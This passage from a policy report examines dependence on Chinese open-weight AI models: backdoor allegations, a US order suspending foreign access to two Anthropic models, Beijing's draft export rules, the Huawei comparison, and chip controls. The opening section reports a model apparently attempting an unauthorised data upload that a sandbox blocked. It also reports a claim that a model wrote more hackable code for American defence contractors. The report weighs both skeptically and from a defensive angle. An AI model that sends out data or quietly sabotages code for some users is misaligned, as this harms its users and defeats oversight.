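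In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying the incident 64 times, giving the model the unfinished upload command and letting it fill in the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Someone stealing data would want it to arrive, so this looks more like a model making up an address than one following an instruction to send data to Beijing.

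Wes points out that the replays began after the model had started the command, so they can't show how often it would start one unprompted. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". That seems right, because nobody has identified a trigger and the file was worthless.

The incident does show how easily a buyer could miss rare behaviour. A company that made 10,000 test calls would have less than a 10% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that by late October people had downloaded the model more than three million times and Alibaba had not commented.

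Another claim from the same month resembles CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek's code. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, publishes a modified version of the model, so it has an interest in the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by November 1. Hirundo says the gap disappeared when it removed the model's political alignment. If confirmed, that result would fit an accidental side effect of political training better than a separate backdoor.

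None of this evidence establishes that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a model it released. The US government may know more than it has published, since the House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex. Public research could also have missed a great deal, because methods for detecting hidden triggers have mostly been tested on small models that researchers poisoned themselves.

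### What open weights allow a buyer to check

All four methods in the table need the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use any of them and has to trust the developer. Anyone can examine a published model, including rival companies and foreign intelligence agencies, and the developer can't recall the copies if a better scanner appears later. A developer that planted a backdoor would therefore risk exposure for as long as copies existed, and one confirmed case would probably make foreign users abandon every Chinese model. That risk is a deterrent, but it would be weaker in a war, when the Chinese government might care less about losing customers.

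Haselhorst and colleagues warn that inspecting a model and finding no planted behaviour does not prove that there is none. Nobody has shown that any of these detection methods works on a model the size of Kimi K3.

A buyer can also limit the damage without knowing whether a model contains planted behaviour. Wes advises companies to check which tools and networks a model can reach and to remove any access its task doesn't require. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload even though no one knew why the model had attempted it. But isolating a model doesn't make the code it writes safe to use.

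## Cases in which access was withdrawn or restricted

Limiting what a model can access does not protect users if the supplier withdraws the model. In June 2026, customers of two American closed models lost access to them in a single evening. Chinese developers have kept publishing weights, although Beijing has begun to set conditions and some licences have become stricter.

### Eighteen days without Fable

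On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Legally, Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

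Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It disagreed with the order, saying the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Its older models stayed available, so a company whose product ran on Fable 5 could switch to a weaker Claude model the same night.

Access returned in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies (Kitson, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, 2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1. Customers who used it through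 the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds waited longer, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations (ICTbusiness, *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*).

In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. One letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make a company cut them off from an AI model. Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments in return for restoring access, so the episode wasn't coercion, but a government could use the same kind of letter to coerce others.

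### How foreign users reacted

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to the order.

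That can only be partly right, because models take time to train and test, and Z.ai and Rio must have started work well before the order. It may have affected when they published and how they advertised. In February, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, had already written that many countries were developing their own AI partly in case the United States restricted access.

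Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that the order greatly reduced trust in American AI abroad. They may well be right, but their evidence consists of announcements by companies and a city with something to promote, and it doesn't show how many customers left. Kitson mentions that Coinbase and Shopify had deployed Chinese open models, but gives lower cost as the reason. Both companies are North American and might have made the same choice even if Fable had never gone offline.

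### Why a downloaded copy would have kept running

Anthropic could carry out the order because Fable ran only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. Z.ai could not have cut off a company in Nairobi that had downloaded GLM-5.2, because the company's questions would not have gone to Z.ai.

If Beijing had sent Z.ai the same letter, Z.ai could have closed its API, stopped publishing new versions and asked Hugging Face to delete the files. People who hadn't yet downloaded the model would have had to get it from someone who had, which the MIT licence allows. The company in Nairobi would have noticed no difference, because running downloaded weights involves no contact with the developer and no nationality check.

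A government can still act against the people who run a model by forbidding companies under its authority to use the weights or ordering a hosting company to stop serving them. After such an order, the host's customers would lose access as suddenly as Fable's did. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious candidate, but their customers can move to a host in another country, whereas Fable's customers had no other source for the model.

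### What Beijing has done so far

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). In July, CNAS (2026) noted that the options went as far as barring public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials also raised treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

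No ban followed, and Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights 20 days after the Reuters report, a day ahead of schedule. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped this release and those of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, so officials must have considered the risk acceptable. That inference is reasonable, but officials may not have decided in time.

Cheung and Wang, writing in August, thought Beijing was moving towards "tiered governance". Under this system, developers could release basic models freely, but would need a security review for frontier models and have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Much of their evidence came from legal scholars. Chen Bing of Nankai University, for example, had proposed a three-tier scheme at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to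 the public. Cheung and Wang acknowledge that none of this was yet law.

The October draft turned part of it into a formal proposal. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, invited comments until November 15 but imposed one duty immediately. Until the final list takes effect, anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad, or licenses it for use there, must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

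In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained how the draft would treat different kinds of export:

| Kind of export | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Controlled, with automatic licences possible for lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
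| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology for generating malicious code with AI | Prohibited |

On October 22, the Yuyuan Tantian account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It said that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by the same day (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

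So far, Beijing has only added paperwork, but officials could use it to delay a release or attach conditions without creating a new procedure. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing wants the world to know it can stop the releases, though whether it intends to do so is unknown.

The draft's wording on cybersecurity may matter most. The draft would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model that is good at writing and repairing code is usually good at finding flaws in it. A strict reading could therefore cover the large coding models that companies such as Anysphere build on. The small Qwen models that make up most downloads seem much less likely to be covered.

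Webster expects officials to intervene only if they see security risks that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweigh the benefits of openness. Webster adds that American companies, whose models are stronger, will probably encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing some warning. Restricting access would also hurt China diplomatically and commercially. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its new World AI Cooperation Organization, and Cheung and Wang describe access to models as the main benefit it offers them. Z.ai's Li Zixuan has said that the company has to be open to sell in the United States because "people just don't accept your API".

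### Stricter licences and closed flagships

Developers can also tighten their terms without an order from Beijing, and two did so in 2026. Moonshot introduced its separate agreement for large hosting businesses with Kimi K3. Alibaba had released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API. Webster attributes this to business reasons, since Alibaba sells cloud services and has the servers to run its own models. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top "Max" model, but followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

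A company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff isn't the clause's target, because it doesn't sell access to the model. A company that rents the model from a large host may pay more if the host passes on the cost. New terms apply only to new models, so if Z.ai put a restrictive licence on its next release, GLM-5.2's users would keep their MIT terms.

Meta attached conditions to its open weights years before Moonshot did. Its Llama licences require a company to ask for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. That affects only a handful of very large competitors, while Moonshot's threshold of $20 million in annual revenue affects many ordinary hosting businesses. With Llama 4, Meta also withheld the licence from individuals and companies based in the European Union. No Chinese developer discussed here has excluded an entire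 region in this way.

Meta may now publish less. Consensus Drift quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and warns that many state-backed AI projects might have to find another base model. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but moved to open release after seeing the attention DeepSeek got for R1. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute within Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who wanted revenue from the API. A ministry that plans to use Qwen for ten years depends on how Alibaba settles such disputes.

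### If releases stopped today

If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, users who run their own copies would lose nothing at first, and hosts could keep serving the existing models.

The model's knowledge would become outdated first. A coding assistant is trained on programming libraries as they existed when its developer collected the training data, and it starts making mistakes when those libraries change. Users can avoid this by giving the model current documentation or connecting it to a search engine. The problem might hardly arise for a customer-service assistant that already looks up each order in a database.

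Security would be harder to maintain. Developers don't usually repair weights that people have already downloaded. They train the next version to resist newly discovered ways of hijacking the model, and after a halt there would be no next version. Attackers could download the same weights and practise on them indefinitely. Users could add filters, restrict the model's access or fine-tune it against known attacks, but a hospital or small ministry would probably have to pay someone to do this. People other than the developer maintain much of the software that loads and serves the model, and they could go on fixing it.

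The capability gap would grow fastest for users who want the best model available. Between June 13 and October 22, 2026, Chinese developers published the weights of at least four leading models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3. That is about one every six weeks, so anyone who follows each release would notice within two months if the releases stopped. Many companies update less often. DoorDash's code reviewer was using Kimi K2.6 in July, the month K3 came out.

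How large the gap became would depend on the other developers of open models. Let c be the number of months by which the best Chinese open model trails the American frontier when releases stop, and r the number of months by which the best open model from elsewhere trails it. If everyone else keeps up the same pace, then t months after the halt a user of open models is behind where they would otherwise have been by:

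$$\text{extra lag}=\min(t,\;r-c)$$

The extra lag grows by a month every month until the rival model catches up with the last Chinese one. The user can then switch, and the loss stops growing. Webster puts c at roughly six months. With that figure and three assumed values of r, the extra lag would be:

| Rival open model's lag behind the frontier | 3 months after the halt | 6 months after | 12 months after |
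|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The difference r − c is close to what Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay. In the top row, Beijing would have annoyed its users and gained very little. In the bottom row, the difference reaches 12 months, at which point they think Beijing would have real bargaining power. A smaller c makes the loss larger. Kimi K3 may have reduced c, since independent evaluators ranked the model third among all model families, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026).

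It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth, because rankings don't measure how many months apart models are. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees used, which suggests a gap, but it could be anything from a few months to more than a year. Europe isn't well placed to fill it. Consensus Drift calls Mistral the closest thing to a frontier open-weight developer outside the United States and China, but describes Mistral's year as quiet. Six state-backed projects in Consensus Drift's index used Mistral's models, the most recent dating from February 2025.

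A halt to Chinese releases would also slow some rival developers. American organisations adapted many of their large open models from Chinese ones, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling. These developers could keep using the last Chinese weights released, but they would have no newer Chinese models to draw on.

American companies could fill the gap much faster. When Kimi K3 was released, OpenAI and Anthropic both had closed models that ranked above it. If either company published the weights of a model slightly weaker than its best, r could fall below c in a day. The compensation delay therefore depends partly on business decisions and partly on politics, because a government that stopped foreigners from using Fable might also object to giving them the weights of a similar model.

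In the meantime, users could pay for access to a closed American model and keep the last Chinese weights on a server as a backup in case the US government ordered access cut off again.

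## The Huawei precedent and models sold with chips and cloud services

American politicians often compare Chinese AI models with the telecom equipment of Huawei and ZTE. According to Sharma, seven senators cited the expensive programme to remove that equipment from American networks when they asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models. The comparison fits downloaded models poorly, but it is more apt for the chips and cloud services that Chinese companies want to sell alongside their models.

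### Removing Huawei from American networks

In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei or ZTE, because it feared that Beijing could use the equipment for spying. The biggest carriers mostly avoided the equipment, but many small rural carriers bought it, largely because it was cheap.

In March 2020, Congress required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American networks, to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment that threatened national security, including Huawei's, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. The carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC could at first cover only about 39.5% of each carrier's costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Congress didn't authorise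 the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

Once the full funding arrived, most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By mid-June, carriers with two million customers or fewer had certified that the work was complete for only 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the other 73 had received extensions.

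Six years after the law passed, less than half of the removal work was done, though a shortage of money caused much of the delay. Sharma adds that no state has been publicly confirmed to have used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. The removal may still have been justified, since Beijing might have saved such access for a war, but the public record supports the Huawei comparison mainly as a warning about how much it costs to change suppliers.

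### Ethiopia's deal with ZTE

For a poorer country, the supplier may also be the lender. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national telecom network. Sharma writes that Western lenders wanted Ethiopia to open up its economy in return, but ZTE's offer had no such condition. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

Ethiopia's government awarded huge contracts without competition and took on repayments lasting more than a decade. It lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Having a second supplier helped Ethiopia get better terms, even though both companies were Chinese. It would have helped much less if Beijing itself had wanted something from Ethiopia.

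Sharma argues that telecom equipment gave China lasting influence, citing Huawei's leading position in 5G patents and its standing to propose a redesign of the internet at the UN's telecom agency. These advantages are real, but neither they nor the Ethiopian deal is an example of Beijing threatening to withdraw equipment to win a political concession. The precedent is much better evidence that customers get stuck with a supplier than that a government will exploit their dependence.

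### A base station and a weight file

A base station is the radio equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. It has little in common with a downloaded model and somewhat more with an AI service on Huawei's cloud.

| | Huawei base station | Downloaded Chinese model | AI service on Huawei's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Huawei has to build each one | Anyone with the file can copy it | Every customer takes up some of Huawei's chips |
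| Removal | Crews replace equipment at each site | Engineers change the model and test the software around it | The customer moves its data and software to another cloud |
| Maintenance | Huawei supplies parts and updates | The user maintains the system but needs the developer for a new version | Huawei does it |
| Remote access | Huawei may have it in order to do maintenance | None, unless the user grants it | Huawei runs the machines |
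| Financing | Large loans, sometimes from Chinese state banks | The weights are free, but the user pays for computing | The customer pays for use |
| Standards | Patents can earn Huawei fees on rivals' equipment | Mostly open formats and software | Huawei's own chip software |

In the latest round of updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers attributed delays to trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% to a shortage of workers, 15% to bad weather and 11% to problems with permits or access to sites. A company replacing an AI model might also be short of engineers, but weather, permits and site access wouldn't delay it. DoorDash's longest estimate for replacing a Chinese model was six months.

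The models could be harder to find than Huawei equipment, though, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out. A carrier knows which of its towers have Huawei radios, but Cursor's customers couldn't easily tell that Composer 2 contained Kimi.

Remote access is a bigger difference. A base station carries other people's calls and stays connected, so a supplier who can update its software could also change what it does. A developer who wanted to sabotage a downloaded model would have to plant the harmful behaviour before publishing the weights, without knowing who would be using them years later.

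China's influence over standards would also be less direct. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that China will shape the design and data formats of AI systems abroad if developers everywhere start from Chinese models. Luong adds that China has long used open technology to create dependencies around the world, but most of the paper's examples are attempts to replace foreign products inside China, such as Red Flag Linux, a government-funded alternative to Microsoft Windows.

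Luong's examples also include MindSpore, Huawei's toolkit for building AI models. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published in 2025 by the German think tank MERICS, reports 684 search results for MindSpore on Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, compared with more than 10,000 for each of the two leading American toolkits. Publishing a tool openly, even with Huawei behind it, evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

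### How a free model could sell other products

Sharma's main argument concerns what customers buy after adopting a free model. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business. Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres) in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Sharma acknowledges that American companies run similar schemes, but people trained by Huawei learn to use Huawei's products.

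*Two Loops* supports this argument less than its title might suggest, because neither loop Luong describes requires anyone abroad to buy a Chinese chip or cloud service. In the first loop, wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories use AI and collect data that improves it.

The best precedent for software that sells chips is CUDA, which developers use to program chips from the American company Nvidia. Because developers have written most AI models with CUDA in mind, switching to another company's chips is costly. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN. If the most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, foreign companies would have a reason to buy those chips. Their engineers would then learn CANN, which would make the companies more likely to buy from Huawei again.

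DeepSeek seemed to take a step in this direction in August 2025, when it announced that its V3.1 model used a number format called UE8M0 and added in a comment that the format was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

The format is simpler than the reaction suggests. To save memory, a developer can store weights as small 8-bit numbers and give each group of them a shared multiplier. UE8M0 is a way of writing the multiplier as a power of two:

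$$\text{weight}=q\times 2^{\,e-127}$$

Here q is the stored 8-bit number and e is the code for the group's multiplier. If e is 120, the multiplier is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, so a stored 3 represents a weight of about 0.023. Chips need very little computation to multiply by powers of two.

Nvidia, AMD and several other companies included the same kind of multiplier in an open standard in 2023, though Sharma calls this a format "almost no one had heard of". A chip without built-in support can convert the multipliers to ordinary numbers without losing any accuracy. Investors appear to have misunderstood DeepSeek's comment, according to Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025). DeepSeek's use of the format may have encouraged Chinese chipmakers to support it, but it didn't tie the model to their chips.

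### DeepSeek V4 on Chinese and American chips

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, was a better test. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists only four. China AI Dispatch lists eight kinds of chip on which a Beijing research institute got V4-Flash working. One of them was Nvidia's, but adding Cambricon, which announced its support separately, brings the number of Chinese chipmakers to eight. V4-Flash has less than a fifth as many weights as the full V4-Pro, so the longer list doesn't show that all eight could run the larger model well.

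In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) of SemiAnalysis measured how V4 performed over its first six weeks. They report that DeepSeek had partly designed the model to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, and that only Huawei and Nvidia had software that ran it properly on the first day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia had such software. This is a significant advance for Huawei, though the analysts had not yet published a direct comparison of the two companies' chips.

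DeepSeek had also let Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, test the model before its release, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. Nvidia's chips still ran it on the first day. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, initially produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, slower than most people read. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made the model run more than 100 times faster.

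Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips takes "days, not years". Moving V4 took no time for Nvidia's chips and a few weeks for AMD's. Engineers spared users most of this work by putting their improvements into free software that anyone with the same chips can use.

A week before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first (Fortune, 2026). But the model ran on both companies' chips on the same day. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepInfer makes Huawei's chips easier to use but also works on Nvidia's.

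The clearest sign that a model can increase demand for chips comes from inside China. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's V4, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were contacting Huawei about new orders for its Ascend 950 chips, Reuters reported. But these companies had few good alternatives, because Nvidia's more powerful H200 had not yet shipped to China. A foreign company that can buy from Nvidia has much less reason to choose Huawei, even if it likes DeepSeek's models. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without paying any Chinese developer.

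American limits on chip sales to other countries could therefore also help Huawei, because a country that can't get enough Nvidia chips is in a position more like ByteDance's. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to much of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May.

### Malaysia and other customers abroad

Malaysia came close to buying Chinese AI hardware and a Chinese model together. On May 19, 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and that DeepSeek would provide a model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that "the full Chinese stack is here". A day after the speech, Malaysia was distancing itself from the plan, and Teo's office had withdrawn the remarks about Huawei without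 explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

It isn't clear how much of the project ever existed. According to the speech, the Malaysian company Skyvast ran the first version on eight Huawei chips, Developing Telecoms reported in *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Malaysia's trade ministry called the project a private one that the government had not officially endorsed, Domino Theory reported. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*. If that is true, either Skyvast got its chips some other way or the speech was wrong.

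The week before, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export rules, although it soon removed those words. Sharma sees Malaysia's retraction as a sign of Washington's leverage over the country. If so, that leverage worked on the chips but not on DeepSeek's model, which anyone in Malaysia could still download and run on an Nvidia chip.

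Malaysia has since reconsidered. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country was seriously evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), but had signed nothing. If it signs, Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, and it would depend on Huawei for repairs and software updates whichever AI model it ran.

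Huawei is also looking for customers elsewhere. The Straits Times (2026) mentions Egypt in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, and *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports interest in that region. On November 30, Huawei's cloud business began renting clusters of Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). It is too early to know how many will sign up.

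So far, countries that adopt Chinese models often get other parts of their AI systems elsewhere. Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, comes in versions built on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A team that has fine-tuned several base models on its own data has already done much of the work of switching between them. Sharma suggests watching for an end to this mixing as an early sign of lock-in.

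Sharma writes that government-backed AI projects in Africa rely heavily on American clouds and grants. If such a project ran Qwen on an American company's servers, the United States could cut off its access to the servers but not to the model.

### Where China's chip output matters

Limits on China's chip production do not stop existing models from spreading, because users can copy the weights and run them on Nvidia or AMD chips.

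Huawei's AI cloud can't grow in the same way, because Huawei must supply computing power for each new customer, as it must for each data centre it builds for a foreign government. If it has too few chips, it has to choose between customers at home and abroad. Dependency on Huawei's computing power is the only kind of model-based dependency that a shortage of Chinese chips could directly restrain.

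Huawei's Ascend chips were in short supply in 2026. Reuters reported in April that Huawei would probably not make enough Ascend 950 chips to meet demand, because American export controls deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek had warned it would have limited capacity to serve V4 until Huawei's large Ascend systems began to "ship at scale" later in the year. According to Stan, the Ascend 950 line was still in limited production in September, and Malaysia was considering the older 910C.

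But a shortage prevents mass sales more effectively than it prevents a few politically important ones. The 3,000 units in Teo's speech would be only 0.4% of the roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei planned to ship in 2026. Even if each unit was a server with eight chips, the share would be about 3%. Beijing could easily decide to commit that many chips to a showcase project in Malaysia or Egypt, much as it once extended $1.5 billion in credit for Ethiopia's phone network.

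A customer who can't get Huawei's chips may run the same Chinese model on American ones, but would still depend on a Chinese developer for the next release.

Chinese cloud companies could also get round the shortage if they can use foreign chips in data centres outside China. Tencent, for example, offered V4 to users around the world through Singapore on the day of its release. If such a service runs on American chips, Huawei's production capacity hardly limits it, and only American rules on who may buy or rent those chips could restrain it.

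## What chip export controls have done to Chinese open models

The developer of an open model needs chips to train it and serve it to customers, and anyone who downloads the model needs chips to run the copy. American export controls have made training and serving harder for Chinese developers, but most people who run copies can buy or rent chips legally.

| Use of chips | Who needs them | Whom American controls reach |
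|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The Chinese developer, in very large numbers | The developer, in China since 2022 and in large rented data centres abroad since November 2026 |
| Serving it from the developer's own data centres | The Chinese developer, with more needed for every new customer | The developer, in the same way |
| Running a downloaded copy | Companies, ministries and hosts around the world | Buyers in countries that need an American licence, whichever model they want to run |

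### The rules since 2022

The controls have changed direction several times since October 2022. Nvidia responded to the first controls by making less capable chips for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues describe in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It later required licences for the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, and this cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock.

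The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to much of the world. Cheung and Wang point out that it also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

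In between, Washington loosened the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not from Nvidia's latest generation. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

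Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the text of the rule specifically mentions undermining these companies' ability to train advanced models.

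The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and its newer B200 about 36,000, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H200s or 330 B200s before the rule applies. Those are enough chips to serve a model to many customers but far too few to train a frontier model quickly.

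### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Chinese companies have legally obtained fewer chips than Washington was willing to allow. Washington approved H200 sales to ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The first deliveries reached China in August 2026, but most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

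By then, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to importing them than the American one. Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, and it had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Chips rented abroad have probably mattered more for training. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres. ByteDance was reportedly deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. That is over 100 times the new threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

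It is too early to measure the rule's effect on models. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and serving them from abroad.

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a front company to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. Court cases can't confirm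 this estimate because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

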